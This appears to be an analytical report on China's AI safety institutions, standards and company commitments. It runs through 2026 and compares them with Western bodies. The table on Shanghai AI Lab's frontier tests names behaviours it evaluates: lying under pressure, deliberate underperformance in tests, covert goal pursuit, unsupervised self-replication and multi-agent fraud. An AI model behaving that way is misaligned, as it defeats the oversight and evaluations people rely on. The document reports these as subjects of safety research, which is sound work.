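The English version of the document is slightly stronger than the Chinese one. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text asks for early warning of such systems without mentioning thresholds. CnAISDA's name also puts safety before development in English but development first in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest this may reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development as the main focus at home. The Chinese wording is the better guide for judging Chinese policy.

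In April 2025, two months after the launch, Xi presided over the Politburo's second study session on AI. Besides the warning quoted earlier, the official readout called for systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". This was more specific than anything in the Third Plenum resolution, and Xi was addressing his own officials, so diplomatic credit is a less likely motive than it was in Paris. But the readout does not specify whether the systems should watch for AI that escapes control, political unrest, or both.

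Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo at that session, warned at the World AI Conference in July that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself. China's leaders have therefore heard from at least one expert who takes this risk seriously. It is not public whether he raised it with them in April or whether they agreed.

### A network without its own laboratory

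Eight organisations launched CnAISDA: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Tsinghua is the hub. It provides CnAISDA's address and telephone number, and Yao, Xue and Fu work there.

CCID differs from the other bodies. It is a research and services body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that also does some work in the military industry and has had little previous involvement in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or may be there to argue for development among the many advocates of safety.

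The British institute had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. It and its American counterpart are parts of their governments, and they test models for dangerous capabilities such as helping an attacker break into a computer network. In 2025 CnAISDA, by contrast, did not test models and, as noted earlier, had no dedicated staff or budget. Even its website seemed to exist only in English. AI Frontiers called CnAISDA "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", so China had not yet built what the Third Plenum had called for. (The same three people wrote the AI Frontiers article and the Carnegie paper, so the two are not independent assessments.)

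The gap in legal powers is much smaller. The British and American institutes both began without the legal power to make companies hand over models, and relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to their major new models before and after release. CnAISDA's lack of legal powers should therefore count for little against China, particularly since Chinese regulators have their own powers over AI companies. Its lack of testers counts for more, because it has no use for early access to models if it doesn't test them.

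The network structure is not suspicious in itself, since Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. The American institute had a difficult 2025, when its founding director resigned and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

CnAISDA's public role had grown somewhat by the second half of 2026. That July, it organised a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, described in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. More than 70 people took part, including conference delegates from the United States, Britain, India and Singapore. The topics were more technical than in Paris and included how to test frontier models and the mutual recognition of safety standards.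 CnAISDA also said it would continue to advance research on safety evaluation.

The work shown still came from CnAISDA's members. Yao presented safety tests developed by a Tsinghua team, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety practices are. The institute's account calls CnAISDA a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue, and does not mention CnAISDA having any staff, budget or authority of its own. This omission does not prove that CnAISDA still has none, but there is no public sign that the main finding of 2025 has changed.

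### What the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested

The strongest technical evidence comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, which is independent of the government and not a CnAISDA member, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It defines red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a model could contribute to one. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine use. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

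Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) then applied the framework to 18 models. It placed them in zones based on where someone might deploy a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible.

| Risk | What the tests looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden piece of text; turning a software flaw into a working attack | All models green |
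| Biological and chemical | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; knowledge of hazardous substances and refusal to share it | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose during tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
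| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to pursue the assigned goal while secretly pursuing another | All models green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without human supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory also found that newer models were gradually scoring worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

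These are largely the risks that worry Western safety researchers, and they have little to do with political censorship. The laboratory also ran some of its tests on Inspect, software built by the British institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese evaluations were converging with American and British ones. The content of the tests matters because the word *anquan* is ambiguous. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another machine addresses loss of control, whatever the officials who fund it mean by *anquan*.

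One reason for caution is that testing methods are immature everywhere, as the Carnegie Endowment notes when discussing a Chinese government-backed framework that called for an "AI safety assessment system". A green rating could mean that a model is safe or that the test was too easy. A month before the Shanghai results came out, Singer and colleagues found that the quality of Chinese evaluations was sometimes unclear.

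Second, the laboratory did not need the developers' permission to test the Chinese models. Eight of the 18 models were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and anyone could download them. The tests are therefore not evidence that Chinese developers let outsiders examine models before release.

Finally, the laboratory can put a model in the red zone but has no authority to make its developer stop. A government that never intended to stop any developer could still fund this research, and might do so to learn what its own models can do.

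### Open models and the 2026 successors

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a February update, covers five risks in more detail. It adds harder hacking scenarios and tests of whether AI agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. It also tries out ways to reduce the risks. The five do not include biological and chemical risks, although the lab had been least able to offer reassurance about these.

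The laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. It sets red lines for cyber, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Its safeguards for yellow-zone models include checking users' identities, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where developers deploy the models. These safeguards work only if the developer keeps control of the model, but many of China's leading models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them.

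Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) address this problem in a companion document from November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Developers can't take back a model after releasing its weights, and users can remove its safety training with a small number of harmful examples. The framework therefore recommends that developers test the most dangerous version a well-resourced attacker could make, as well as the version they plan to release. It also recommends that an open model count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Under the framework, developers should release a yellow-zone model in stages or to approved users, and should not release a red-zone model at all.

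This is a change of emphasis from 2025, when Fu presented CnAISDA and defended open models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She argued that open models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Tse and colleagues still see large benefits in openness, but they also call its risks irreversible, and a leading Chinese developer of open models co-wrote the document.

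Tse and colleagues also give an example of restraint in practice. Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then gained access through Z.AI's own service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay went against Z.AI's commercial interest, because a company that competes through open models wants people to download them quickly. But Z.AI helped write this account of its own conduct, and it did eventually publish the weights. Tse and colleagues also don't mention any government order, so the episode is better evidence about Z.AI than about the Chinese government.

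The framework is voluntary. It leaves out loss of control because its writers found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk, and they intend to add it if such evidence appears.

### Beijing-AISI

Zeng also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which works as a safety institute for the city and appears to test Chinese models. In February 2026 it published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks. Most of the contributors also belong to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so it is hard to tell how much capacity Beijing-AISI has added.

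In November 2026 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the critics of the race narrative discussed earlier, led a study for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation backed by the Chinese government. Contributors included Xue Lan and staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The study, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), lists loss of control, deception and self-replication among the catastrophic risks, but says the conditions that could trigger them are poorly understood. Where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keeping the option of shutting a system down.

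The study also assesses how well 24 countries are prepared. Fewer than 30 percent of them had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, and the study calls for ways to check whether those who make safety commitments carry them out. Chinese experts are therefore asking for the kind of verification that China's own commitments lack. But the study says its conclusions "do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country".

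### The US listing of the Beijing Academy of AI

In March 2025, a month after CnAISDA's launch, the US government put BAAI on the Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The government generally uses the list for organisations it links to foreign military activity. Americans can still talk to BAAI, but the boundary between discussing AI safety and transferring technology is unclear. AI Frontiers expected the listing to discourage contact, since an American researcher might need legal advice before running a joint test with BAAI.

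Such lists have also disrupted wider academic contact. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* reports that Chinese scientific societies boycotted a leading AI conference in March 2026 after it barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing a US sanctions list. But contact has not ended. Singapore has worked with BAAI on testing models for weaknesses, and Americans attended CnAISDA's meeting in July 2026.

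The listing makes CnAISDA harder to judge, because if the body ran few joint tests with American institutions, the cause could be Chinese reluctance or American law. The United States may have good security reasons for the listing, but it also loses a chance to see how Chinese evaluators work.

### Whose intent the bodies reveal

Beijing gave up very little to create CnAISDA. Its members already existed, the government gave it no authority over companies, and nobody could punish China for letting it lapse. Outsiders can see its meetings and read its members' tests, but they can't tell whether the meetings or tests have changed any decision about a Chinese model.

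The arithmetic used earlier gives a rough idea of how strong CnAISDA is as evidence. Suppose a China willing to restrain itself would have set up some national safety body with a probability of 0.95, and an unwilling China with a probability of 0.85, to gain a place in international discussions. Setting up the body would then raise a 50 percent estimate that China is willing to about 53 percent. Now suppose that, having decided to create a body, a willing China would choose a network without staff or powers with a probability of 0.7 (since other countries also chose networks) and an unwilling one with a probability of 0.85. The estimate then falls to about 48 percent. With these guesses, CnAISDA is almost no evidence either way about China's willingness to restrain itself. A funded institute that tested models before release would have been much stronger evidence.

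Yao's and Zeng's warnings are probably sincere, but they are evidence of their own beliefs, not necessarily the leadership's. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against superintelligence, compiled Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The collection includes a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and its sources range from the Bletchley Declaration to a press report on one Chinese expert. A reader who counts such statements without asking who made them will overestimate the leadership's concern. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, a much calmer view than Yao's.

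Singer and colleagues also believe that the experts behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried, whereas the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global governance. CnAISDA's design fits this reading because the government gave it a diplomatic role and left out the functions that could have slowed Chinese companies down.

Singer and colleagues also argue that the experts may still change policy. Academics in China often carry ideas to the leadership, and CnAISDA's launch raised the standing of its experts. Chinese leaders also have a selfish reason to listen, since an accident in a Chinese laboratory would cause them more trouble than one at a foreign company whose products most Chinese people can't use. Singer and colleagues saw the specific language of the April 2025 Politburo session as a sign that the experts might be influencing the leadership.

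The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is still thin. Zheng, who briefed the Politburo, is not among the leading figures AI Frontiers lists for CnAISDA, so any influence on Xi may have come through other advisers. In October 2025 the same three authors concluded that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action against risks on a global scale. The frameworks and tests of 2026 are real progress by researchers and at least one company. A government decision to fund a permanent testing staff, or to make a developer wait for its results, would be clearer evidence of influence on the state.

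## What China enforces on its own AI companies

China requires AI companies to test their models before offering them to the public, and it can suspend a service that breaks the rules. These tests mainly check for prohibited content, such as political subversion, discrimination and pornography. They do not check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. Chinese regulators have written about those dangers too, but mostly in non-binding documents.

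### What a promise of *anquan* can mean

The word *anquan* covers at least three things in Chinese AI policy. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) distinguish the extreme risks that foreign researchers usually mean by "AI safety", the cybersecurity of AI models, and the "content security" of politically sensitive topics. A Chinese promise of AI safety may therefore mean preventing a catastrophe, keeping criticism of the Party out of chatbots' answers, or both.

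Translations can hide this ambiguity. The official English title of China's main standard for generative AI services uses the term "security requirements". CSET's translators chose "safety" because the text is mostly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate sabotage. A foreign reader who saw only the title might expect "security" to mean rules about hackers and "safety" to mean rules about dangerous AI, but most of the standard is about neither. The criteria for failing a model are a more reliable guide to what the standard covers than either title.

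The meaning of "loss of control" is also unsettled. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI. The glossary starts from the ordinary meaning, which is that a system stops working according to its rules or its users' intentions, or that people lose the ability to manage it. A faulty chatbot would meet the first description, so an official who warns about loss of control may not mean an AI that resists being switched off.

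### Filing a model before release

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* are the basis of its compulsory system. Seven agencies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or spreads harmful falsehoods. Providers must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property.

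A provider must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This means a service that could influence what large numbers of people think or do. The April 2023 draft would have required anyone offering generative AI to the public to apply for an assessment first, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final version is narrower but probably still covers every popular chatbot.

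After launch, a provider whose model produces illegal content must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and serious cases can lead to criminal charges.

The scope of the measures makes sense for political content but much less for loss of control. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A model that nobody outside the company can use will not sway public opinion, but it could still copy itself to another machine or attack a network during testing. Even if the filing assessment covered such behaviour, it might come months after the dangerous model first ran.

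### What the security standard tests

The measures do not explain how to carry out the assessment. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards and answers to the Cyberspace Administration, filled this gap in February 2024. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the committee told companies what to test and asked them to submit the results when they filed. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on these requirements, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

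The national standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, a group that includes terrorism and obscenity as well as subversion. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate answers and unreliable answers in sensitive fields like medicine and finance.

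A company first samples each source of its training data. If more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy" material, the company may not use that source. It then filters the remaining data, partly with a list of at least 10,000 keywords that it updates every week.

The company then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and refreshes them at least once a month. It tests the model on a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of every listed risk. In a separate test, the model must decline at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

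The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China classed the standard as "recommended", which normally makes compliance voluntary. But the standard supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy the regulator in some other way. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

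The standard's 31 risks do not include loss of control, help with biological or chemical weapons, or help with cyberattacks. Companies must look for hidden backdoors and defend their models against attack, but these measures do not test whether a model would help hackers. A regulator could probably treat a recipe for nerve gas as "other content prohibited by laws", which is one of the listed risks, but the standard contains no instruction to test for one.

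In the 2024 version, TC260 also told providers to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. This was the only passage on frontier risks, and the drafters left it out when the document became a national standard. They may have done so because the passage had no test or pass mark, and the standard was built around measurable requirements.

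Adding frontier risks to the list would not be enough either. Suppose a revised standard included biological weapons as a thirty-second risk, with 50 of the 2,000 questions, the current minimum for each political risk. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 25 would still score 97.5 percent if its other answers were acceptable, well above the pass mark of 90. An overall pass mark may be good enough for defamation, where one bad answer does limited harm, but biological weapons would need a separate pass mark close to 100 percent.

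### The Safety Governance Framework and the rules of 2026

The frontier risks missing from the standard appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first published in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. According to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), that version said developers must not train models on sensitive data about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The April 2025 national standard contains detailed rules for filtering training data but does not include this prohibition.

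TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the main changes as a more refined classification of risks and a system for grading them. On catastrophic risks, Sheehan and Singer report that the new version warns that extremists could use AI to acquire knowledge about weapons, and that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It also calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. But for the risks of open models, it proposes little more than better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others.

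Chinese experts regarded the passages on extreme risk as important. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website (China Daily, 2025). He wrote that the framework was meant to protect, among other things, humanity's long-term survival. The regulator is unlikely to have published the commentary if it wanted to keep such ideas out of Chinese policy.

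Sheehan and Singer also think the framework was meant mainly for readers in China. The authorities released it during China's Cybersecurity Week, although the UN General Assembly met a week later and would have been a better place to impress foreigners. Its domestic audience makes the framework stronger evidence of official thinking than a speech at a summit. But it covers nearly thirty risks without showing which the Party ranks highest, and no company has to follow it.

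Two newer sets of binding rules have changed little on frontier risks. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes an article on AI that supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article mainly describes what the state should do, and it doesn't single out catastrophic risks or set a test for models. Rules on AI services that imitate human companionship took effect in July 2026. They respond to worries about emotional dependence and other harm to users, which are very different from the risk of an AI evading its developers' control.

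| Document | Does it bind companies? | Loss of control | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes | No | Not named | Not named |
| TC260 requirements, 2024 | In practice, through filing | Named, but no test | Named, but no test | Malware named, but no test |
| National security standard, 2025 | Formally recommended, but used in filing | No | No | Only attacks on the model itself |
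| Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the risk of malicious models |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Yes, but with no test for models | Not named | Not named | Not named in the AI article |
| Rules on humanlike AI services, 2026 | Yes | Not their subject | Not their subject | Not their subject |

### The companies' commitments

The voluntary commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024 come closer to foreign ideas of frontier safety. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares them with the commitments sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Both groups promised to have testers attack their models to find severe risks, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to create internal structures responsible for safety. Some of the wording is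 identical, and Singer concludes that the Chinese text probably drew directly on the Seoul one.

The largest difference is that the Chinese commitments have no red lines. In Seoul, companies promised to identify levels of risk that they would not cross and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. Singer found no equivalent pledge in the Chinese text, which covers data and infrastructure protection more fully and includes a promise on open-source models. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after an earlier crackdown had hurt the technology industry. This fits China's record at the summits, where its government signed general principles but not texts about thresholds.

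The commitments are voluntary but have some official weight, because the alliance that organised them operates under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer points out that the same alliance produced an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 whose ideas later went into binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If this happened again, the companies would have promised in 2024 what the state planned to require a few years later.

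The 2025 reissue under CnAISDA put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, according to AI Frontiers. There is no public explanation for DeepSeek's absence from the reissue, which may have a mundane cause. But DeepSeek's models are among the most capable in China and anyone can download them, so the revised commitments lost one of their most important signatories.

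### What the companies had done by 2026

Chinese AI companies have a poor record on frontier safety. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that had published policies for managing severe risks. They include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. METR compiled the list before several of the twelve revised their policies in 2026.

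The most detailed comparison from 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts used 37 indicators to grade each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in the four areas most relevant to the Chinese rules and commitments.

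| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.AI | D- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F |
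| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside review of those tests. Risk assessment was one of the main commitments the 2024 signatories had made. None of the three had published a safety framework. The reviewers called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity". The overall grades of Z.AI and DeepSeek had also fallen since the previous edition in late 2025.

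Z.AI and Alibaba did much better on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content, and both scored higher there than Meta, xAI and Mistral. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment, not their own leadership on safety. Their scores support this, since they did relatively well in areas the state regulates and failed in one where it requires nothing.

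The grades have weaknesses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, so any safety work they kept private would have earned no credit. One of the seven reviewers was Zeng Yi, who helps lead CnAISDA. The indicators include endorsing a public statement on superintelligence, which a careful company might decline to do. The grades also use evidence only up to June, so they miss some progress that Z.AI made later, through the staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and the framework for open models that it wrote with Concordia AI in November.

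American companies have also backed away from voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Outsiders could see this because the companies had published their earlier frameworks, which could be compared with the new versions. DeepSeek never published its thresholds, so a similar retreat would be much harder to detect.

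### Convergence, or a shared word?

Commentators on these documents dispute whether Chinese and foreign experts now worry about the same dangers. Singer called the 2024 commitments evidence of a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in the two countries, and he and Sheehan read Framework 2.0 as a sign that China's policy community is increasingly concerned about catastrophic risks. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

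Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies the Chinese media and the Party's control of information, thinks this convergence is largely imagined. He argues that foreigners see the word "safety" and miss the political control that comes with it. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the 2024 commitments contributed to the national security standard, and its draft was public months before they signed. He therefore considers the standard a good guide to what the companies meant by "safety".

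Colville also looked at sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write, in which advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. He then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and only gave assurances that the government protects the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model suggested some, along with government-sponsored ones. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that the political rules affect what users see.

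The text of the binding rules mostly supports Colville. The national standard puts political content first and omits the catastrophic risks that Clark has in mind. Sheehan and Singer do not really dispute this, writing that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and that this is unlikely to change. The two sides disagree much less about the rules already in force than Colville's criticism might suggest.

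The non-binding texts fit the convergence view better. One framework warns about terrorists acquiring weapons knowledge and recommends circuit breakers for AI, so it uses "safety" to mean more than censorship. Colville's evidence shows that political control is part of what Chinese regulators mean by *anquan*, but not that it is all they mean. Political control and AI safety can also reinforce each other, because a Party that insists on controlling what citizens read has an obvious reason to fear an AI that nobody can control.

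The important disagreement is therefore about whether frontier risks will move from the framework into binding rules. Sheehan and Singer think China's system turns guidance into rules faster than the American one does. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards within four months of publishing the first framework, and standards on labelling AI-generated content followed. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Emotional dependence on AI became the subject of binding rules less than a year after it appeared in Framework 2.0.

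The 2024 requirements mentioned the frontier risks of deception, self-replication and biological weapons, but the 2025 standard did not. This counts against the forecast, though not decisively, because the authorities issued the standard five months before Framework 2.0 came out. The grading standard will be a better test. If it makes companies measure dangerous capabilities and delay models that score too high, Sheehan and Singer will have been largely right. If it grades models only by the sensitivity of the industry using them, that would support Colville's view.

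### What Beijing is willing to make companies pay for

The filing system disproves a broad version of the restraint claim, that Beijing would never burden its own AI companies. Chinese developers have to discard training data, pay people to review it, rewrite thousands of questions and wait for the authorities before launching a service. American opponents of regulation who ask whether China would do the same overlook these requirements. However, the rules restrict the content a model gives the public, not how powerful it may become, so they are not evidence that Beijing would hold back a capability because it was dangerous.

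The missing tests are only weak evidence that China is unwilling to restrain its AI companies. Checking models for help with biological weapons would add little to the work companies already do, and even a government determined to race would want to keep such weapons from terrorists. Officials may instead not yet consider the danger urgent, or may not trust the available tests. Suppose there was a 40 percent chance that a China willing to restrain its companies would have made some frontier test compulsory by late 2026, and a 20 percent chance that an unwilling China would have done so. The absence of such a test from the binding rules described above then lowers a 50 percent estimate of willingness to about 43 percent.

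A compulsory test would be only modest evidence in the other direction, for the same reason. Beijing would have to do something harder to show that it will burden companies to reduce frontier risks, as it already does for other dangers. It could, for example, order a leading developer to delay a powerful model because it had failed a test for loss of control. The authorities can already suspend a public service, but they would need a new rule to stop a company from training such a model or using it internally.

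## The Global AI Governance Action Plan and the Shanghai organisation

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is mainly a plan for spreading AI. The official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), devotes only one of its 13 points to safety. Most of the others concern building AI systems, supplying them with data and electricity, and helping more countries use them. A year later China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body with much the same priorities.

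| Subject | Points | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Access and capacity-building | 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 12 | Use of AI in industry and public services, open-source software, joint laboratories and training for developing countries |
| Infrastructure and data | 4, 6, 7 | Data centres, clean power, shared datasets, energy efficiency |
| Standards | 8 | Dialogue among national standards bodies, with a role for international ones |
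| Safety | 10 | Risk assessment, testing, emergency response, tracing of misuse |
| Forums for governance | 11, 13 | The UN as the main channel, exchanges among companies and researchers |

The sorting is rough because a few safety clauses appear under other headings. Point 5 mentions technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, and point 9 calls for public bodies to assess the safety of their AI systems regularly. Point 12 suggests platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. Such recognition could become important because it requires countries to agree on what to test, but the plan lists it among forms of help for developing countries, alongside "matchmaking events" for the AI industry.

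### Safety proposals without duties

Point 10 calls for timely risk assessment, a system for testing and evaluating AI, and management by category and tier, which usually means stricter rules for riskier uses. Countries would share information about threats and develop emergency responses. The point also calls for more interpretable models, ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse, and more spending on research.

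Any of these could be the start of a useful agreement, but the plan makes no one responsible for them. Nearly every sentence begins with "we need to", and "we" could be China, the conference that formally published the plan, or all countries. The plan doesn't specify which capabilities evaluators should test for, what result should stop a release, or whom a government should call in an AI emergency. It commits no money, and the only date it contains is the one in the name of the UN's 2030 development agenda.

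The plan is also less specific about danger than other texts China had endorsed. The Bletchley Declaration named cybersecurity and biotechnology, and CnAISDA's founding document had raised existential risks only five months earlier. The Action Plan refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and to keeping AI controllable, but does not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control. The most likely reason is that many of the governments it addresses have no frontier developers and worry more about being left behind. Seven weeks later, Chinese regulators warned about weapons in a framework for domestic readers, so the omission is weak evidence of how worried Beijing was.

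Exclusion might explain why China is missing from the Bletchley and Seoul texts on testing and thresholds, but it can't explain why the Action Plan, which China drafted, proposes no danger threshold. China could have proposed one for each state to apply to its own companies. The omission is modest evidence that Beijing did not want international thresholds in 2025, though a plan meant to attract developing countries was not the most natural place for them.

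### The 2023 Initiative and the American plan

The Action Plan builds on the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023, as the American National Standards Institute notes in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). Xi unveiled it at a gathering of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's global investment and infrastructure programme. The 2023 initiative already contained most of the plan's principles, including respect for sovereignty, tiered risk management, testing, and a larger voice for developing countries. The plan added practical detail, mostly about computing power, data and industry.

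The plan leaves out the Initiative's statement that AI should always remain under human control and its request that countries, especially major ones, be prudent about military AI. Beijing had not abandoned either idea, since Xi was still using the phrase about human control with Trump in late 2026. But the plan turned the Initiative's development principles into actions much more fully than its safety principles.

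The White House had published its own AI Action Plan three days before the Chinese one. AI Frontiers calls the Chinese plan a "competing vision", and the two differ in tone. The American plan aimed to win a race and export American AI to allies, while the Chinese one invited everyone to cooperate. But the American plan was more specific about testing. It recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also assigned most of its tasks to named federal agencies. Neither plan set a level of danger at which development should stop, so the Chinese plan's friendlier tone is a poor guide to which government would slow down.

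On 17 July 2026, the NDRC and other Chinese government departments jointly issued a more practical follow-up, so this time there were agencies responsible for carrying it out. Its eight areas include the supply of data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

### How WAICO came about

China proposed the organisation on the same day as the Action Plan. Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November, and by June 2026 the government was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reported that no country had formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July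 2026. The next day, Xi opened the city's annual AI conference in person for the first time.

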